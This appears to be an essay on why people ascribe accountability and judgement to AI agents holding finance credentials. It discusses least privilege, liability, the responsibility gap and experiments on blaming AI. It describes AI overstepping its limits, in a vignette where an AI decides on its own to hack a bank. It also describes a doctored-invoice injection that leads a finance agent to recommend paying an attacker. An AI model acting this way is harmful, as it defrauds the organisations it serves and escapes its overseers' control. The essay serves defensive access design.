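# Attributing Human Accountability and Judgement to AI Agents with System Access

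## Credentials, accountability and the human qualities ascribed to AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, not only by producing text. A company might use one to handle its invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the order, updates the supplier's record if the address or bank account is new, and schedules the payment, without anyone having to step in. The company has to give the agent an account on the finance system and the permissions a clerk would need to do the same work.

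A clerk who handles invoices can answer for a mistake, stops when a payment looks wrong, and belongs to an occupation with standards. Staff and managers often attribute these qualities to an AI agent that does the same work, and some access rules only make sense if the agent has them. This is a case of anthropomorphism, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe as a natural tendency to project human-like qualities onto things that are not human. Fluent language encourages it. How much it matters depends on the possible consequences, which may be serious when the agent can move money.

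### Credentials and permissions

Official definitions of an agent agree on the essentials. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that can make decisions and act under limited human supervision to reach complex goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies also count an agent's privileges among its key attributes, which seems right, because without access to the finance system the invoice agent could only write about invoices.

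The software around the model places the text of an invoice in the model's input. The model produces a structured request, for instance to replace the bank account number on a supplier's record with the one on the invoice. The software sends that request to the finance system with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act there. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, points out that a fixed API key (a string of characters that one program presents to another) does not prove who is presenting it. Any person or program that gets hold of the key can use it.

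The finance system then runs two checks. Authentication establishes who is acting by requiring the sender to show that it controls the key or password bound to a particular account. Authorisation determines what that account may do. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines it as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes by evaluating the requester's attributes. Suppose the invoice agent's account may schedule payments of up to £50,000. A request for £48,000 passes both checks, but neither verifies that the bank account belongs to the supplier.

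Permissions come from people. NIST's entry *privilege* defines a privilege as a right that an authority sets out in policy or rules. So if the invoice agent can change bank details, somebody at the company either decided that it could or didn't rule it out. The usual guide is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The rule is older than today's agents, and NIST's entry *least privilege* already covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users.

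Limiting an agent to the minimum access it needs is harder than doing the same for a fixed script. Booth and colleagues ask their reviewers how anyone can set that minimum when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. For invoices, at least part of the answer is easy, because no single account needs to both change a supplier's bank details and pay into them. Finance departments have long divided those two powers between human clerks.

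Some companies let the agent use the finance manager's own login instead of a separate account, so it can do everything she can. The log then shows the manager's name whether she or the agent acted. NIST warns that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability, especially in financial transactions, where it matters that nobody can falsely deny having made a payment.

### The three attributions

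Accountability means being the party who must explain an outcome and on whom others can impose consequences for it. Security engineers also use the word more narrowly. One of the definitions that NIST collects describes a property of systems, that an action can be traced uniquely to one entity. Another describes a person who has equipment or keys in her care and is answerable to the proper authority for their loss or misuse. The invoice agent can easily satisfy the first NIST definition if it has its own account, since every payment in the log then carries its identifier, but this doesn't make the agent answerable. A third definition combines the two ideas, tracing activity to individuals whom others may then hold responsible. This works well as long as each account belongs to a person. Activity on an agent's account can be traced only to software, so somebody needs to have recorded beforehand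 who is answerable for the agent.

Risk judgement means recognising that a permitted action could do serious harm, and stopping or asking because of it. Authorisation already deals with forbidden actions. For example, if a clerk receives new bank details from a long-standing supplier with a request for urgent payment, a good clerk phones the supplier first, even though the finance system would let her pay at once. Testers can check whether an agent behaves comparably by sending it suspicious invoices and counting how often it stops, without first settling whether software understands anything.

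Risk judgement and accountability can also exist separately. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, roughly the capacity to pick out what matters morally in a situation and judge it fittingly, from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility for one's conduct. A careless clerk may show little moral competence and still be accountable for what she does. An agent that flagged almost every fraudulent invoice would have excellent risk judgement, but the company could not discipline it for the one it missed. The invoice agent fits what Freire and colleagues call an "agentic tool", a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy, without any presumption of human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

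The remaining attribution is a professional identity, which consists of a title, role or expertise that people ascribe to an agent and the standards of conduct they expect from it. The company might introduce its agent as a "senior accounts-payable specialist". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, recommended something close to this at the CES trade show in 2025, when he told companies to "onboard them just like you onboard an employee". Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, an article for a security vendor, quotes the remark and asks whether agents should then have job codes in the HR database. She concludes that companies cannot manage agents as employees, partly because agents have no designated owner responsible for their actions. The lack of an owner is more a company's choice than a fact about agents, since a company can name one at any time. But the worry about titles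 is sound, because people may expect the same conduct from an agent as from a human specialist with that title, even though the agent lacks the specialist's training, references and career to lose.

### Who caused the payment, who explains it and who pays

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with new bank details. The agent updates the record and schedules a £48,000 payment, and the money is gone by Monday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more technical version. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. Because every step ran under a trusted account, the logs look legitimate and the fraud takes longer to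 find.

The fraudster's email, the model's output, the decision to combine two permissions in one account and the failure to make a phone call all contributed to the loss. The list gets longer when several agents share the work. In another of the agencies' scenarios, separate planning, retrieval and execution agents produce a faulty payment, and investigators struggle to determine which component or design choice caused it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that tracing causes through a network of agents might identify a single culprit but will more likely end in a compromise between several partial ones. So "the agent did it" can be true as a statement about causation and still settle very little about who is accountable.

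In a fraud, moral blame falls first on the fraudster. Whether anyone else deserves it depends on what they knew and could reasonably have done. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* relays a scenario from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, in which a finance agent processes a doctored invoice and recommends urgent payment to the attacker's account. The finance manager trusts the agent's explanation and approves the payment. Because her approval is the last human act on record, the audit trail leads to her. She may well be accountable for the approval, yet deserve less blame than whoever made her the only check on hundreds of such recommendations.

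A company can assign accountability, unlike causation, before anything goes wrong. It does so by naming a human owner who answers for what the agent is allowed to do and what it does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds this into a technical scheme that separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties the agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time, through a signed credential that the owner issues and can revoke early. If the invoice agent's owner revoked its credential on Monday morning, further payments would stop, but the owner would still have to explain the payments made on Friday.

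Naming someone as an agent's owner does not by itself give her control over it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents and the people around them often implicitly treat the owner as responsible, but the agents do not reliably act as if they were accountable to her. The owner may therefore have to explain conduct that she neither ordered nor could practically have prevented.

Then there is the £48,000. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it, and it need not fall on the person who explains. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should go to whichever party is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, and sketches a division:

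- The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, unsafe automation under its control, and missing logs.
- The platform on which the agent acts would answer for, among other things, negligent authentication.
- The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, or for knowingly overriding required warnings.

The invoice fraud fits this division badly. The payment was within scope, the platform authenticated the right account, and the company gave no dishonest instruction. "Unsafe automation" is the closest heading, but the provider would surely reply that the company chose the permissions. *Delegation Rights* concedes that its model does not produce a unique liability rule. The company bears the loss until the dispute is settled.

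*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for developing ways to hold an AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. Its argument rests on situations in which the search for a responsible human fails, because the owner has died while the agent keeps running or has hidden behind anonymous shell companies. Those gaps are real, but the finance department's situation is very different, because the company knows exactly whose agent it is.

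### "Identity" and "role"

Two ordinary words do a lot of the work of carrying human qualities over to software.

In a company directory, an identity is an account. NIST defines digital identity as an attribute or set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context, so an account number with a few labels is enough. "Identity" can also mean a professional self, as when someone thinks of herself as an accountant, or being a particular person, with a standing that others must respect. The security advice to give every agent its own identity uses the word only in the directory sense. NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This ties the agent more tightly to its operator, though a reader from outside the field could easily think "first-class" gives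 the agent a higher status.

Ascribing human qualities to AI agents is an understandable mistake, because the vocabulary of credentials developed around people. NIST's glossary defines authentication as showing that one is the "subscriber" to whom an account belongs, and gives a driver's licence as an example of identity evidence.

"Role" is especially confusing because both of its relevant senses can apply when setting up a single agent. In access control, a role is a set of permissions. NIST describes role-based access control as a system in which administrators assign each user one or more roles, each with its own privileges, so that security follows the structure of the organisation. In a prompt, the written instructions given to a model, a role is a character, as in "You are a meticulous senior auditor." Freire and colleagues report a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to understand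 a language model's dialogue as role-play, which makes it possible to describe the performance without attributing to the system the human properties it portrays.

The auditor prompt may change what the invoice agent writes, and perhaps how often it queries an invoice, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions. Assigning the agent's account to the "Finance Manager" access role changes many permissions, whatever the prompt contains. Problems start when people confuse these two senses of "role". NIST's entry for *role* also lists a third meaning, the named duties or job functions within an organisation, which makes the confusion easy. For example, an administrator sees an agent with the job title of finance manager, looks up the access role of the same name, and grants the agent permissions that the company designed for a person who can be dismissed.

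### The missing-safeguard test

Much human-sounding talk about agents is harmless, and a company would waste its time trying to police all of it. Such talk matters when a safeguard would be missing if the agent lacked the quality people assume it has.

Applying it means identifying the human quality that a rule or design assumes the agent has, supposing the agent lacks that quality, and checking what else would prevent the harm. This reasoning resembles defence in depth, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes as layering safeguards so that if one fails, others may still succeed. Attributing a human quality to an agent becomes dangerous when someone counts that quality as one of the safeguards.

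Staff call the invoice agent Penny, but no safeguard depends on the personality the name suggests. Without it, the payment limit would still be £50,000 and the same people would still review the same reports. That would change if reviewers began to skip checks because they thought Penny was careful, but they would then be relying on the agent's supposed carefulness and no longer just using a name.

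Under the company's payment policy, the agent "will use discretion" before scheduling payments above £10,000. If the agent has none, every payment between £10,000 and the £50,000 limit goes out unchecked, including the fraudster's £48,000. The policy describes a good employee where it needed a control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. A rule along those lines would work whether or not the agent has discretion. The finance system would hold any payment above £10,000, and any payment to a recently changed bank account, until a named person had rung the supplier on the number already on file.

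The test shows that the company is depending on the agent's discretion, and so needs either evidence of that discretion or a second layer of protection. It does not show that the agent lacks discretion, and the agent may have more than the clerk it replaced.

The same question applies to the people who approve an agent's actions. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. A rule that sends the finance manager two hundred requests a day is a safeguard only if she is still paying attention at the two-hundredth. The six agencies recommend that agents stop by default and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain scenarios, and this advice needs similar care. The default is an ordinary control if a fixed rule outside the model detects the uncertainty, for example by flagging a bank account that changed this week. But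 if the model has to recognise the uncertainty itself, the default relies on the model's risk judgement and should supplement the payment hold, not replace it.

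## Why people see judgement and responsibility in software, and whether it can bear them

Whoever wrote that the invoice agent "will use discretion" was probably using a phrase that came naturally, not applying a theory of machine minds. Psychologists disagree about why such phrases come naturally, and their explanations lead to different predictions about when staff will trust or blame an agent, and about whether it helps to remind them that it is software.

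### Three sources of anthropomorphism

People anthropomorphise some things much more than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, attributed much of that variation to three factors:

- Elicited agent knowledge: people know far more about humans than about anything else, so they reason from that knowledge when something unfamiliar resembles a person.
- Sociality motivation: people who lack company look for it in pets, gadgets and gods.
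- Effectance motivation: people want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and treating a thing as if it had a mind seems to help.

The invoice agent writes like a clerk and does a clerk's work, so a manager who knows nothing about how it operates will rely on what she knows about clerks. On this theory, she should do so less as she learns how the agent fails. Freire and colleagues, however, doubt that knowing one is dealing with a computer is enough to prevent "linguistic pareidolia", their term for perceiving a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Sociality probably matters least for permissions, since finance departments don't usually grant payment rights out of a need for social contact.

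Effectance implies that people may anthropomorphize a machine more when it malfunctions. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, asked two groups of students how often their computers went wrong. Students with more troublesome computers were more likely to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63). Other factors, such as how much each student knew about computers, could also explain these correlations, so the researchers had 32 people rate thirty gadgets and varied only the descriptions. For a furry alarm clock called Clocky, some participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze, and others read that it would do one or the other, outside their control. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets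 as more humanlike, but the averages were 2.02 and 1.69 on a seven-point scale, so on average they saw very little mind in either kind.

They also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient. If this carries over to AI agents, odd behaviour makes an agent seem both more like a person and less efficient. People would then be more likely to attribute a mind to an agent after an incident, when the company is deciding whom to blame. In a final experiment, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and understandable. An explanation such as "Penny got confused by the new template" may satisfy people for the same reason, although it doesn't identify which line of the invoice led to the changed bank details.

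### Social responses without belief in a mind

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and reciprocated their help. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that people did this even while denying that computers warranted social treatment. Nass and Moon therefore rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation and argued that people apply social rules out of habit, without believing that the machine has a mind or considering whether the rules fit. Training staff in how agents work should reduce the problem if Epley and colleagues are right, but if Nass and Moon are right, staff could pass the training and still defer to Penny.

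One of the results they reviewed was that viewers thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. The title "senior accounts-payable specialist" might similarly lead people to rate an agent's work more highly, though judging television programmes is very different from approving payments.

Sharing an evaluation with a computer may influence people more than being told they are on its team. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank twelve items by their importance for desert survival, exchange information with a computer and then rank the items again. The researchers told some students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team", and told some that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The team label had no significant effect, but students who expected a shared evaluation moved their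 rankings further towards the computer's and thought its information was better, although everyone received identical information. A company that worries about staff deferring to its agent should perhaps focus less on the organisation chart than on shared incentives, such as a bonus for the finance manager that depends on how many invoices she and the agent clear together.

These experiments are old, and the best-known of them has failed to replicate. In the 1994 original, a computer tutored participants and then praised its own teaching. Participants who evaluated it on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the tutor. Each group had only ten people. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 participants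 and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. She adds that participants today may assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) responds to the failed replication by asking which configurations of a computer lead people to treat it as a social actor again. An agent that converses and remembers is a much better candidate than a desktop from the 1990s, but the effect may wear off. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people become less polite to an AI over the course of an interaction, and faster than they do with each other. If people treat agents most socially while the agents are new, they do so when the company is setting the agents' permissions, which stay in place until someone changes them.

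How human a chatbot seems and how much people trust it also depend on partly different traits. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show varying degrees of warmth and competence, and 58 of their 115 participants talked to these versions. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Trust depended mainly on competence, with a smaller contribution from warmth. The participants were mostly young, they discussed subjects such as biology and relationships, and none of them had to decide whether the chatbot could spend money. Still, people presumably grant permissions to an agent more because they trust it than because they find it charming. Removing the name Penny and the friendly tone might therefore make the agent seem less human without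 changing its access. A meta-analysis of text-based chatbots, described by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, found that the average effect of such cues is small.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought attributing goals to machines was often good practice. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will behave as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she reasons that the computer won't take her knight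 because it doesn't want to lose its rook.

The intentional stance works better than physics or the design stance for predicting what the invoice agent will do. Physics is hopeless for this, and the design stance doesn't get far because nobody can list in advance what the model will produce for every invoice. After watching the agent for a week, a security engineer might say that it wants to clear its queue and believes whatever it reads about a supplier in the latest email. She can then predict that a forged email will lead it to change a bank account, and she can put a hold on such changes. It would be silly to forbid this way of talking when it helps her prevent fraud.

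But her way of talking doesn't imply that the agent is accountable. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that the test of the stance is whether it predicts behaviour, not whether the system really has intentions. Dennett's position became bolder. An earlier definition, quoted in Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023), leaves open whether intentional systems really have beliefs, but *True Believers* holds that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in enough detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

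Even the bolder view gives little support for holding software accountable. According to Dennett, the strategy of predicting behaviour from goals and information works on clams and thermostats. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Thinking this way was useful for protecting a water pump, but it didn't make the lightning accountable. A system can fit a pattern of goals and information perfectly even when other people can't demand reasons from it or impose consequences on it, as accountability requires.

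The stance carries a risk for anyone designing access. Its user starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, then revises downwards as needed. A manager has a lifetime of experience with people to guide her revisions, but very little with a new agent. So she may predict that the agent will be suspicious of a changed bank account because a sensible person would be. She would be basing that prediction on what she would do in the agent's place, rather than on what the agent had done, as the engineer did.

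### Whether an agent can be accountable

Seeing a thing as humanlike has implications for whether people regard it as accountable, as Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) observe in *Social Cognition Unbound*. Whether it actually is accountable is a separate question. The argument against goes roughly like this:

- P1: A party is accountable for an outcome only if it can answer for its reasons for acting and is open to sanction.
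- P2: Current AI agents cannot answer for their reasons in the sense that accountability requires.
- P3: Current AI agents are not open to sanction in the sense that accountability requires.
- Conclusion: Current AI agents are not accountable.

The conclusion follows from P1 together with either P2 or P3, so a critic has to refute either P1 or both P2 and P3.

P1 describes what a party needs in order to serve as the safeguard a company wants when it relies on accountability. The company wants a party that has a reason to take care beforehand and can give an injured supplier an explanation and some redress afterwards. One could object that P1 settles the question by definition, since the invoice agent is already accountable in the security engineers' narrower sense, but that sense doesn't cover this role.

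A more serious objection to P1 is that companies aren't human, yet they are routinely held responsible. Peter French defended the idea that companies can be morally responsible in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes. A capable AI agent arguably meets these conditions fairly well.

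Companies can be accountable, which refutes the view that only humans can be. But P1 doesn't require humanity, and companies satisfy it by means that agents lack. A company has officers whose job includes explaining its reasons, and it has assets that a court can seize. Its directors and shareholders feel the loss, which gives them a motive to prevent another. People could build something similar around an agent, for example by giving it a fund to pay claims. A defrauded supplier might be glad of the fund, but someone would have to put the money in, and any pressure to take more care would fall on that person. The arrangement would be a sensible form of insurance in the agent's name.

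P2 looks weaker than it did a few years ago. If asked why it paid the fraudster, the invoice agent will explain clearly, quite possibly better than a flustered clerk would. It may also try to get the payment back and add a note to its memory to check such invoices in future. The explanation may be false, since a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily a faithful account of the computation behind its answer, as Freire and colleagues point out. But people also misreport the causes of their own behaviour, and their employers still hold them accountable.

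A better defence of P2 concerns commitment. If the clerk says she paid because the email came from the supplier's usual address, she has taken a position. Her manager can question her about it next month and reproach her if she later acts against it. An agent's explanation carries much less commitment. Freire and colleagues cite findings that the values a model expresses can shift with the wording of the prompt, and that models can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives. A second investigator who rephrases the question might therefore get a different explanation. But this is a matter of degree. More consistent models with better memories would narrow the difference, and P2 could gradually become false.

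P3 is harder to refute. Sanctions make people careful in advance because people have something to lose. A company can retrain an agent to change what it does, or shut it down to stop it from making further payments, but replacing a faulty brake also prevents accidents, and nobody thinks of that as punishing the brake. Freire and colleagues note that human moral decisions affect the lives of those who make them, which would not be true of a hypothetical "moral" language model. Dennett (2019) makes a similar point in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, comparing robots to Superman and arguing that they are too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

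If a threat of shutdown in its prompt did make an agent check invoices more carefully, the threat would be a useful control, and the company might reasonably keep it. It would still be hard to identify who or what the sanction punishes. The same model may run thousands of other agents, which carry on as before. If the provider retrains the model, the system that made the payment no longer exists in the same form. The company bears most of the punishment, because it loses its invoice agent and must pay for a replacement. The £48,000 is also still missing. P3 would need to be reconsidered if a future system had interests of its own that people could damage. For current agents it seems true, and together with P1 it is enough for the conclusion.

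### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes neither a machine nor the people behind it can be held responsible for what it does. On his account, a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict roughly what it will do. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has this control, but a learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict or sufficiently control it. It would then be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine itself can't sensibly be held responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

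The invoice agent's model may stay the same from one invoice to the next, so it doesn't quite fit his description. But control is still a problem, in a different form, because the agent's behaviour depends on text that nobody at the company has read.

Some philosophers deny that there is any gap. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that whether a gap arises depends on human choices about how to develop and use the technology, not on the technology alone. Her argument is very strong for agents with credentials, because somebody always grants the permissions. Even if the company could not have predicted this particular payment, it could easily have predicted that an unpredictable system able to change bank details and send money to the new accounts would eventually pay the wrong person.

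Daniel Tigard objects in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices. People can respond to wrongdoing by demanding reasons, imposing sanctions or revising their view of someone's character, and if one response doesn't fit a case, another may. He thinks these practices can even apply to the machines themselves. Some of the practices may, but that wouldn't help a company that was relying on the threat of sanctions to make its agent careful.

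The hard case for both replies is a company that did everything right. It separated the two permissions, tested the agent and held unusual payments for review, but still lost the money by a route nobody had foreseen. Blaming anyone might then be unfair, and to that extent Matthias has a point. But the human owner can still explain what happened and change the agent's access, and somebody can still bear the loss, whoever turns out to be legally liable. Much the same is true when a well-maintained lift breaks down. There might still be nobody who deserves punishment. John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people will go on wanting someone to punish and could pick the wrong target.

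### Blaming the computer or the nearest person

People can blame the machine itself. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), identified four barriers to accountability for computer failures. Many people build a system, so no single person seems answerable for it. People accept bugs as inevitable. Software owners claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. And people use the computer as a scapegoat. Blaming the computer is tempting because it was one of the causes, and it was often doing work that a person used to do, so people easily put it in that person's place when they explain the failure. If a bank employee tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, the conversation tends to end before anyone asks who configured the computer.

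Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the reverse in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a human who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions for which years of automated flying had prepared them badly. Much of the blame still went to the pilots.

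These accounts predict opposite errors. After the invoice fraud, Nissenbaum's predicts that the company would announce that its AI had made a mistake. Elish's predicts that the company would discipline the finance manager who clicked "approve" on that payment and on two hundred others the same day. Neither account shows how often each error occurs, which would take experiments on blame to find out.

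Whom people blame probably depends on how close a human was to the final step. When an agent makes a payment without approval, the agent is the easiest thing to blame, especially if it has a name and has been behaving oddly, since people more readily attribute a mind to something unpredictable. If a manager clicked to approve the payment, people can blame the manager instead. The audience probably matters too. A company might tell its suppliers that the AI failed while recording in its own files that the manager did. In both accounts, whoever gave the agent its permissions receives little blame.

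A human owner with no real control over her agent could also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not prevent. The company would do better to name someone who can change the agent's permissions and switch it off, and to give her enough time to check what it is doing.

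## Experiments on how people blame AI systems

Psychologists use vignettes, short stories that differ in one respect, to test whether people blame the computer or the nearest person. Some participants might read that an employee polluted the groundwater and others that a robot did. Participants then rate how much blame the actor deserves, how much it caused the harm, or what it knew. Because the researchers assign the stories at random, a difference in average ratings comes either from the change in the story or from chance.

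Most of these researchers also report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Recklessness

Recklessness is the attribution closest to risk judgement, because people are reckless only if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people in the United States a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields. In different versions, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows this or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many people in the area seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

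Participants rated the action about equally wrong whatever kind of actor Jarvis was. Their ratings depended more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, which accounted for roughly 19% of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22% in ratings of blame, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. The kind of actor accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blame, and the robot received somewhat less blame. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the harm as that the employee did. They might have meant this loosely, as when someone says a thermostat knows the temperature, so Stuart and Kneer offered weaker wordings, such as "had information" and "knew" in quotation marks. Participants did not favour these wordings more for the robot than for the human.

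However, participants had just read that Jarvis knew, so they may only have been repeating a fact from the story. A companion experiment makes this less likely. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told all 347 participants that the robot was aware of a 20% chance of pollution, but varied how sophisticated it was. Participants were much more willing to agree that the robot knew it was endangering people's health if it had concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking than if it lacked those concepts. Sophistication accounted for 35% of the variation in these ratings and 13% of the variation in blame. Adding something like emotions made no further difference. The invoice agent can discuss fraud fluently, so people would probably credit it with knowing the risk, whether or not it would stop a fraudulent payment.

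Strangely, participants in the 2021 experiment with the three kinds of actor blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect and suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a human who can answer for it. That would help a defrauded supplier, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). In the companion experiment, which used nearly the same story, the outcome had no significant effect on blame for the robot.

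### Who chose the means

Nobody gives Jarvis a goal in the fertiliser story, but people give most AI agents one. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote a story in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack into accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Fifty participants rated both Henry and the AI from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and Henry 45 (d = 0.66). They also considered the AI more of a cause of the losses (80 to 42, d = 0.78) and better able to foresee them (68 to 38, d = 0.69).

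In four further experiments, Carro and Lagnado changed who decided what, and who else was involved. Between about 50 and 80 people read each version. Their average ratings for blame included these:

| What happens in the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack a bank | 47 | 87 | – |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | – |
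| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing it could help attack banks | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| The AI chooses hacking while the user leaves it unsupervised, and the developer had skimped on security tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |
| The AI chooses hacking, and the story divides it into a language model and a tool that acts | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | 28 | – |

When Henry ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI (d = 0.96), although the AI carried out the theft. When the AI chose the method, they blamed the AI more. It made no detectable difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. Letting the AI choose the means therefore seems to be what matters for blame, and it is also what makes an agent useful. A company does this when it tells its agent to clear the invoice queue without specifying how.

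Participants still judged a person more harshly for the same decision. In a version with the roles reversed, an AI tells Henry to generate money quickly, and he decides on his own to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice (d = 0.94). When the AI explicitly told Henry to hack the bank and he did, he got 87 and the AI 57. People can therefore blame an AI quite heavily and still think a human should have known better.

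*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) did not find this gap. Its three studies gave 628 participants stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed an actor more if it had violated a norm, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether the actor was human or machine. The results may differ when both are at fault. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports on research that asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human driver and an intelligent car shared control and both made mistakes. Respondents put more of the blame on the human, as Elish would have expected.

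If blame follows violations of norms, it is hard to predict how people would judge the invoice agent. Hacking a bank is a crime whoever does it, but the invoice agent broke no access rule, because it paid an invoice from its own account and within its limit. It most obviously failed to meet a professional norm, since a competent accounts clerk phones the supplier before paying into a new account. People may apply that norm more readily to a "senior accounts-payable specialist" than to a payment script, in which case the title would increase the blame. None of these experiments varied a job title, so this is a guess.

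### A tool with a share of the responsibility

Calling a system a tool does not stop people from holding it responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 participants a story about a driver whose AI assistant could warn of danger, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story varied in whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible.

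When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points lower (d = 0.54) and the assistant 47 points higher (d = 0.95) if the assistant had been active rather than inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the car avoided the crash, the active assistant's rating was 137 points higher than the inactive one's (d = 3.49, a very large effect) and about the same as the driver's. Yet participants firmly described the assistant as a tool in every version. It made no difference whether the assistant used a voice or a vibrating wheel.

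In a second experiment, 194 people read about crashes involving an ordinary warning system, with no mention of AI. Activating the system did not increase its share of the responsibility. Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility between driver and device only when AI is involved. The evidence is good for the device's share, but weaker for the claim that only AI reduces the driver's. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, not far from the 28-point fall with AI, although the main analysis did not find the 17-point fall statistically significant.

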